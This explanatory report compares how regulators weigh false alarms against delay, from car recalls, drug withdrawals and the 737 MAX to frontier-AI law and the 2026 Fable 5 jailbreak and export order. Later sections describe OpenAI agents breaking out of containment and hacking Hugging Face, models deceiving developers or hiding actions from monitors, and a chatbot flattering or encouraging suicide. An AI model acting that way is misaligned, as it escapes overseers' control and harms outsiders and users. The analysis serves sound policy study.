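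When reports were misleading, alarms came sooner but flagged less severely harmed groups. The approximate count test was even faster, but at β = 1.6, when applicants with poor finances reported most, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The test correctly detected that these groups were over-represented among the reports, but they were hardly more harmed than anyone else.

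The e-value test did better than its guarantee because it found groups that really were harmed, but a regulator without the full data could not have been sure of the harm. When applicants with poor finances reported most, relative reporting reached 2.7 for one group. A regulator that allowed for this would have to divide 1.8 by 2.7, and could conclude only that the relative risk was at least 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm.

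### From mortgages to chatbots

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied similar tests to a chatbot, using 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy became more common after OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in May 2024. A test for growth of more than 5% would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before complaints about the model's flattery led OpenAI to withdraw an update.

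The alert depended on how software had sorted the posts into topics. The test never raised an alert about therapy when it used the topics the software had learned from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks. The researchers also chose therapy knowing that it had become a concern. A test on posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, but the researchers doubt that anyone would have thought to monitor such posts. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect, so a post about therapy is not necessarily a report of harm. The alert would have been a reason to examine conversations, but not evidence that the model was hurting people.

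Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their position paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, that people may try to manipulate a reporting system or may not use it. They also note that testing questions more complicated than a single hypothesis remains an open technical problem.

The groups can also be batches or versions of a product. The 2025 paper on mortgages and vaccines suggests comparing batches of a medicine, and a regulator could compare versions of a chatbot in the same way. If a new version handles 10% of conversations but accounts for 30% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of three. The company can count the conversations exactly, which removes one uncertainty, but the comparison still assumes that users of both versions are equally likely to report a failure.

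## How should false alarms be weighed against delay?

A regulator setting the false-alarm rate for any of these tests has to compare the harm from needless action with the harm that a delay would allow. Past cases give some idea of both, although people hurt by a delay are much easier to count than those hurt by a false alarm.

### Ten years with a faulty ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, for instance when the driver's knee knocked the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The known death toll was then 13. By the end of 2015, GM's compensation fund had accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. The fund rejected 91% of claims. In 74% of the deaths it accepted, people in the car were partly responsible,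 for example because they were speeding or not wearing a seat belt.

In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported to NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), contractors filed this complaint under headlight switches. In September 2007, an NHTSA employee proposed investigating air bags that had not opened in Ions and Chevrolet Cobalts, and attributed 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths to the problem. A panel declined the proposal that November without recording why.

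Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed the circumstances of the crashes, since the occupants weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator had also argued that complaints were no more common than for similar cars. NHTSA's acting head defended the decision in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014). Modern air bags are designed not to open in some crashes of this kind, and staff believed that the bags could still open for up to 60 seconds after a car lost power. Friedman also said that GM had withheld critical information.

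These were reasonable grounds for doubt, but the comparison with similar cars was a poor test. Air bags stay closed for ordinary reasons in every model, so the total can hide a new cause. By 2007 NHTSA had investigated two fatal Cobalt crashes with the ignition in the "accessory" position. In one, a Wisconsin state trooper had concluded that the ignition position probably kept the air bags closed, but two NHTSA employees read the report without noting that conclusion. If staff had counted only crashes with the ignition out of "run", the Cobalt might have stood out, much as the vaccine clots did once doctors counted only those with low platelets. A House committee's majority also criticised NHTSA's reliance on complaint trends and its outdated knowledge of air bags, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*.

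The panel asked for further monitoring, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. When staff looked again in 2010, the complaint rate had fallen by nearly half, so they dropped the matter.

Fear of false alarms was part of the problem. About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, and one division chief told the auditors that repeatedly opening investigations that didn't lead to recalls could damage NHTSA's credibility with manufacturers. The head of the screening division wanted every proposal for an investigation to show a severe hazard, a high rate of complaints and a likely cause. NHTSA's lawyers said that a severe hazard plus either of the other two was enough to force a recall, so the division was demanding more evidence to open an investigation than the agency needed to force a recall.

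### Delays with medicines

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in the United States in 1999. The following year, the VIGOR trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis recorded 20 heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib and four among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Nobody could rule that out because the trial had no placebo group, but to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

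The FDA added the results to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. Merck stopped selling the drug in September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe compared it with a placebo. In that trial, 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo.

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the trials in order of completion. In the trials finished by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33). VIGOR supplied much of that evidence, so the result might not have persuaded someone who believed Merck's explanation. But the explanation could be tested, and almost four years passed before a placebo trial settled the question. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra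 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They calculated that range by applying the increase in risk to the number of prescriptions, so it is much less certain than a count of cases.

Long delays are common in withdrawing harmful drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal. For the middle half of cases, the delay ranged from one to 15 years. The median was three years for drugs launched after 1960, with no consistent improvement over time. Drugs whose side effects were published sooner were not withdrawn any faster after publication.

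A first report may have been too weak to act on, so six years may overstate how long regulators ignored good evidence. The review also covers only withdrawn medicines. It leaves out medicines that turned out to be harmless despite equally worrying first reports, and regulators who acted on every first report would have withdrawn those too.

The review also found that 179 of the 462 medicines, or 39%, were withdrawn in only one country. Either that country raised a false alarm or the others were too slow, unless the medicine's benefits differed between countries. For 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was at the level of case reports, so it would often be hard to tell which explanation was right. The share of withdrawals based on such evidence fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched since 2000, although the later figure is based on only 26 medicines.

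### Alarms that may have done harm

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, is often cited as a false alarm. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled 42 trials and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% interval 3% to 98%). Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, compared with 72 in the somewhat smaller comparison groups. Critics objected that most of the trials were short and not designed to study heart attacks, and that other ways of pooling them gave results compatible with no effect. In September 2010 the FDA restricted the drug to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and European regulators suspended it.

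The FDA lifted the main restrictions in 2013, after independent researchers re-examined RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients. They found about as many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with rosiglitazone as with older drugs (ratio 0.95, interval 0.78 to 1.17). But RECORD's original estimate for heart attacks alone was a 14% increase, with an interval from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. That interval includes Nissen and Wolski's figure, so the restrictions may have been needless, but RECORD didn't prove that they were. Even if the drug was harmless, restricting it in 2010 could have been sensible, since other diabetes drugs were available. Few patients went back to rosiglitazone, so lifting the restrictions did not undo their effect.

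Warnings are milder than restrictions, but they can still do harm. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In the 24 trials it relied on, about 4% of young patients on the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and no patient died by suicide.

The FDA's warnings about antidepressants may have discouraged treatment that would have helped. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, used records from 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with projections of earlier trends. In the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below the projection, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers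 used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% above it. Deaths by suicide did not change.

Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) replied that the proxy misses most suicide attempts, and that national surveys and hospital data showed no similar rise. The original study also had no comparison group unaffected by the warnings, so other changes in those years could have affected the result. The fall in prescriptions is therefore better established than the rise in suicide attempts. Some of the patients who went without a prescription may not have needed the drug, so the fall was not necessarily harmful in every case.

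The evidence on the 2021 pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine is weaker still. Americans were receiving more than three million doses of COVID-19 vaccine a day when the pause began, and the daily figure fell to about two million over the next month. But a decline was likely anyway, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had supplied less than 5% of all doses and most people who were eager to be vaccinated had already had an injection by mid-April.

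The survey evidence is mixed. KFF, a health research organisation, interviewed adults in the second half of April, and about a fifth of those not yet vaccinated said the news had changed their minds about vaccination. For some, this meant only that they no longer wanted that brand. The share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64%, though it might have risen further without the pause.

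Even a small loss of confidence would have mattered. By the agencies' own estimates, withholding a million doses from women under 50 would prevent one or two deaths from clots. If the pause also deterred 10,000 women aged 50 and over from getting vaccinated, about four of them would die of COVID-19 within a month. The main risk of the pause was therefore that it would discourage vaccination among people who were hardly at risk from the clots.

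### The break-even probability

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability p that a product has a certain problem. If it acts and the problem isn't real, the needless action costs C. If the problem is real, acting averts harm L, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. The expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is p × L. The regulator should act if the second is larger:

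p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 9, the regulator should act once the probability exceeds 10%. Nine out of ten actions taken exactly at that threshold would be false alarms, but the tenth would avert as much harm as the nine false alarms caused together.

GM's recall gives a rough idea of real values. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), an exhibit from a congressional hearing that GM apparently wrote, puts the cost of recalling 778,563 cars at $41.3 million, or about $53 each. A companion exhibit, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), gives a range of $14.2 million to $37.7 million for slightly fewer cars. In 2013 the US Transportation Department valued preventing one death at about $9.1 million. If the switch was faulty and a recall would prevent 45 deaths, the recall would avert about $410 million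 of harm, or $370 million after subtracting its cost. That is nine times the cost of a needless recall, so the threshold is again 10%. If the recall would prevent only 13 deaths, the threshold is 35%.

Opening an investigation requires far less evidence. Suppose an investigation costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding a defect if there is one. If the defect is real, investigating averts about $185 million of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a defect is above about 0.5%. NHTSA's 70% success rate is an average, so its least promising investigations could have had a much lower chance of success. With a few dozen staff, opening one investigation could also mean neglecting another. But the gap between 0.5% and 70% is so large that the agency was very probably investigating too little.

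To apply the rule, a regulator also has to turn evidence into a probability. The usual method is to express the starting probability as odds and multiply by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the problem is real than if it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose one suspicion in 1,000 turns out to be right, so the odds start at 1 to 999. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence must therefore favour a real problem by 999 ÷ 9, or 111 to 1. In the earlier example of Wald's test, five failures in the first million uses were enough to act, but they favour a real problem by only 33 to 1. Six failures give 99 to 1 and seven give 296 to 1, so a regulator with a 10% threshold would wait for the seventh.

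### Choosing between a warning and a withdrawal

Each action on the regulator's ladder has its own values of C and L. The figures below are invented and use a scale on which the full harm from a real problem is 100.

| Action | Cost if needless | Net harm averted if real | Better than nothing above | Better than the next milder action above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 19 | 5% | 5% |
| Restriction | 10 | 40 | 20% | 30% |
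| Withdrawal | 60 | 90 | 40% | 50% |

The last column is the relevant one. If the probability that the problem is real is 45%, withdrawing the product is better than doing nothing, but restricting it is better still. Moving from restriction to withdrawal adds 50 to the loss from a false alarm and only 50 to the harm averted, so it isn't worthwhile until the probability exceeds 50%.

A regulator can also wait for more data. With C = 1 and L = 9 as before, suppose the probability is 20%, both losses build up evenly over ten months, and a one-month study will settle the question. Withdrawing the product for good has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1, or 0.80. Leaving it on sale during the study exposes people to a tenth of the harm, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Pausing sales during the study has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, so a pause is the best choice.

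That assumes sales return to normal if the study clears the product. If a needless pause permanently halved the product's value, as publicity might, the expected cost of pausing would be at least 0.40, and the regulator should leave the product on sale while it waits for the study. This is why it matters whether the vaccine pause damaged confidence and whether patients returned to rosiglitazone. Software has an advantage because a company can usually switch a feature off and on again without asking customers to come back.

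Waiting helps only if someone is collecting data that could change the decision. NHTSA was supposed to be monitoring the Cobalt after 2007, but nobody was assigned to do it. Four of the eight NHTSA screeners whom the auditors interviewed considered a monitored proposal essentially rejected. Merck and the FDA could have learned about rofecoxib's heart risk sooner if someone had started a placebo trial to measure it in 2000.

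### Whose costs, and whose estimates?

Adding up harms and benefits hides who receives each. When an airliner keeps flying with a suspected fault, the passengers take the risk while the manufacturer and airlines save money. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mostly endangered younger women and mostly protected older people. A regulator can give more weight to people who can't see or refuse the risk, but the formula doesn't determine how much. Deciding separately for each group often works better. Officials could have recommended other vaccines to women under 50 and kept Johnson & Johnson's for everyone else, so that protecting one group didn't endanger the other.

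Regulators may also try to minimise blame instead of harm. A patient who dies of a side effect can be identified, and the family may sue, whereas nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a warning hadn't put the doctor off prescribing. This suggests that agencies will act too readily. The ignition switch case suggests the opposite, because the manufacturers who would have complained about a needless investigation were well organised and the future crash victims didn't know who they were. Agencies probably act too slowly while a harm is obscure and overreact once it is in the news. Publishing the estimates of C, L and p behind each decision, including decisions not to act, would make both errors easier to see.

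The threshold is harder to use if L has no obvious limit, as some people believe is true of the most capable AI systems. If the possible harm is a million times the cost of acting, the threshold is about one in a million. Nobody can distinguish that probability from one in 100 million, so almost any suspicion would justify almost any restriction. The rule becomes more useful if L covers only the harm that this action would prevent before the next chance to decide. The benefit of a one-week pause would then include preventing a catastrophe that might happen that week, but not one that might happen in ten years and that later action could still prevent. If the harm could become irreversible within the week, this doesn't help, and the regulator has to rely on arguments about how the harm would happen, because reports and failure rates can't measure such small probabilities.

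People also disagree about the starting probability. If one suspicion in 100 is right, the example requires evidence of 11 to 1, but if one in 10,000 is right, it requires 1,111 to 1. A company and its critics could agree on all the data and still disagree about a recall. The record of earlier alarms can narrow the dispute. One of ten signals from the Vaccine Safety Datalink held up, and 11% to 15% of the alerts from EMA's main rule concerned known side effects. A regulator with a similar system could start from about 10% for a new alert. It should not then count the evidence behind the alert again, because the 10% already reflects it. Regulators of a new kind of product have no such record to use.

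### Fifteen predicted crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, has a numerical rule, which it used after a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, but the order did not mention MCAS. According to The Columbian, FAA staff estimated on 3 December that if Boeing never corrected the software, there would be 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet.

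A score above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a safety directive. The MAX scored 770 times that, but the FAA had already issued a directive, so it had complied with the rule. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

The prediction covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which makes it a weaker case for grounding than it sounds. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, gives the fleet's life as 30 years. If each aircraft flew for that long, the FAA was predicting about one crash per 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Only 387 were in service by March 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in the seven months to July was about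 2%.

The FAA also has a guideline for how long a fix may take. For large aircraft, a draft of the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* sets the limit at the point where about three deaths are expected. With 387 aircraft, the December estimate reaches three deaths after four to five months, so under that guideline the fix should have come before July. But the Ethiopian crash came after just over three months, so a deadline in April or May would not have prevented it.

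The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover. The predicted number of crashes is proportional to that figure. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about 20%, and if one in four failed, about 45%. Crews had faced the fault on two known flights, both in the same aircraft, and the second had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash in two such flights would be just 2%. The directive was meant to make recovery more likely, but the House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, when FAA guidance assumed four. Boeing had no record of telling the FAA about the test pilot's response time.

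The FAA defended its estimate by saying that pilots are part of the safety system and that the estimate was meant to show how quickly Boeing had to fix the software. Boeing's own analysis agreed with the FAA's, according to FlightGlobal. After the second crash changed the inputs, a new FAA estimate on 12 March supported the grounding. But the figure for pilots had never been reliable. A former FAA engineer told The Columbian that in a different analysis, FAA pilots gave hugely varying answers to the same question, and the engineer settled on one in 100 as reasonable.

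The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance compares only a single best estimate with the threshold. It recommended a written procedure for handling uncertainty. When the plausible range spans the threshold, the FAA could collect more data or put more weight on principles such as having a backup. Because MCAS relied on one sensor, the backup principle would have counted against leaving it in service.

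The break-even rule would have been no safer with the same inputs. Suppose that grounding the fleet cost $400,000 per aircraft per month, or about $1.1 billion over seven months. The FAA's figures imply four or five expected deaths in that time, which the Transportation Department would have valued at about $40 million, so under the rule the fleet would have kept flying. If one crew in four failed to recover the aircraft, the expected deaths would be about 115, valued at roughly the cost of the grounding. The FAA could have found out which failure rate was closer to the truth by putting 30 ordinary crews in a simulator without telling them what to expect. If one crew in four failed, the chance of all 30 recovering would have been about one in 5,600.

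## What must be shown before a government can restrict a frontier model?

The FAA had a number to compare its estimate with, but no law on frontier models provides one. As of late 2026, most of these laws require companies to report certain incidents but don't let the government stop a model. The European Union can take a model off the market, but has apparently never done so. The United States has no law written for that purpose, yet in June 2026 it used export controls to force a company to withdraw two models within a day.

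### The European Union's steps from report to recall

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society, so a risk can qualify before anyone has been hurt. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely.

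Under Article 55, these companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 3 of the Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so a near miss of the kind that a medical device company would have to report to the FDA is not a serious incident under the AI Act.

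The voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for a company's first report of harm involving its model. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Suspected result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
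| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The AI Office can investigate a model on suspicion alone, without waiting for a serious incident. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The Office can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and request access to it, including its source code.

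Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" measures "where necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission can request mitigation if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so these requests are close to orders.

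The explicit evidence requirement applies to mitigation, the milder measure. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so on a literal reading the Commission could withdraw a model it had not evaluated. A company would reply that a recall can't require less evidence than a mitigation, and EU courts would probably be sympathetic, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The literal reading would still help the Commission in an emergency, when an evaluation might take too long.

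Article 94 also gives the company procedural rights from the EU's general law on product safety checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip the wait for a response if the matter is urgent.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026 and has apparently not yet published a decision under Article 93, so it is unclear how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated". A repeatable demonstration of a dangerous failure should be enough to show that the failure exists, but whether it creates a risk across the EU also depends on how often people could trigger it and what harm would follow.

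### California and New York require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

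- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

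The European and Californian definitions cover different events. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide and the user dies. In the EU, the company would have ten days to report the death if it reasonably suspected a link. In California, it probably wouldn't have to report the death under SB 53, because one person's death doesn't count as a catastrophe and the developer hadn't lost control of the model in the ordinary sense.

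Suppose a model working inside the company hides its actions from a monitoring system, and staff catch it before any harm occurs. California could require a report if the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but the EU's AI Act would not treat it as a serious incident. A regulator that wanted to find rare failures early would need both California's kind of report, which is better at capturing warnings of a disaster, and the EU's, which is better at capturing individual deaths.

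New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lists much the same reportable incidents as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report them. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed that ban, which was the closest either state came to a test like NHTSA's for unsafe vehicles.

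Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state stop a model. Each allows the state's attorney general to seek fines, of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A state that receives an alarming report has to persuade the company to act or use another law.

### One day in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the Trump administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

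Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, they then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Even in the case of DTN's air bag inflators, NHTSA published its evidence first and issued an order 27 days later.

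Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the controls were necessary.

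Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. One statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also allows the department to require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither test requires evidence that the product is defective or has hurt anyone. The department can also apply them by private letter, as it had done fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

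The legal tool fit the suspected problem poorly. If a jailbreak made Fable useful to hackers, American hackers could use it too, but the order as written left them with access. It also covered nationals of every foreign country, although the military-intelligence regulation concerns a specific list of countries. The most basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, mainly argues that users never see the model's weights or code, only its answers. Mayer Brown notes that the department itself had advised three times that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

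An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review, which makes it hard for a company to have a judge examine the evidence.

### What the evidence was

The government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and considered the vulnerabilities in it minor.

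According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

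Both sides accepted that the safeguards had failed. One repeatable demonstration was enough to establish that, because every user had the same model and safeguards. They disagreed about whether the failure gave attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere. Officials could have tested this that day by running the same prompts on other public models, without needing months of incident reports.

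Anthropic had an interest in the result, but its claim was easy for others to check. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a second-hand summary, reports that a White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The government has not published that proof, so it's impossible to tell whether it went beyond what Anthropic described.

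Officials also gave different reasons for the order, each of which would need different evidence:

| Reason | Source | Evidence that would support it | What would justify lifting the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had bypassed the safeguards | Sacks, in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* | A repeatable jailbreak that gives attackers new abilities | A fix |
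| The government's own defences weren't ready | An official, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) | Vulnerable government systems that the model could help attack | Better defences |
| The model was more capable than any rival | An official, in the Axios story about Amazon | Tests comparing its abilities with those of other models | Perhaps nothing, unless the capability standard changed |

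The order applied "until further notice" and set no conditions, so Anthropic couldn't know which problem it had to solve. A patch should have been enough if the reason for the order was the jailbreak, but if the reason was the government's own defences, no change to Fable's safeguards would have strengthened them.

### What changed before 1 July

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It also cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic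 restored access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

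Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards, including those in place when the government issued the order, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Even if that is accurate, strong safeguards can still have holes, so it doesn't prove the order was needless. But the published evidence suggests that the government mistook a real but minor failure for a dangerous new capability.

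A pause of a few days, with a stated question to answer, could still have been reasonable, because officials had a report from a credible company, the possible harm was large, and software can be switched back on. An order with no end date that cut off customers around the world for more than two weeks is harder to justify. Anthropic may share the blame for the delay. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials wouldn't have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

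The order has affected other companies too. An executive order of 2 June had called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now treat such requests as compulsory because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or what evidence would keep one off the market.

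### What California must prove against OpenAI

SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model, but the state can ask a court to do so under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. The Florida Attorney General's office had already sued OpenAI in June, also alleging a public nuisance.

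California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack on this company. In *Ballard v. Uribe*, a 1986 negligence case, California's Supreme Court asked whether the general category of conduct at issue was likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. If a court applied this test here, the state would need to show that running such agents with such weak containment was likely enough to lead to an attack on an outsider.

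The best evidence would be earlier incidents that OpenAI knew about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates and details of those incidents matter more than the total. Only escapes before July would show that the company had been warned, since later ones would just show that the problem continued. An agent that deleted the wrong file would be weak evidence that another might attack a company, whereas one earlier attempt to break into an outside system could be stronger evidence than all the other incidents combined.

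Nobody has published how many tests produced those incidents either. Without that number, the state can't calculate a failure rate, but it may not need one to prove foreseeability. The rate could help determine whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, though, together with the severity of the possible harm and the cost of better containment.

OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that's true, the company is withholding the records that would show what it knew. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This defence is awkward because a risk known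 to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

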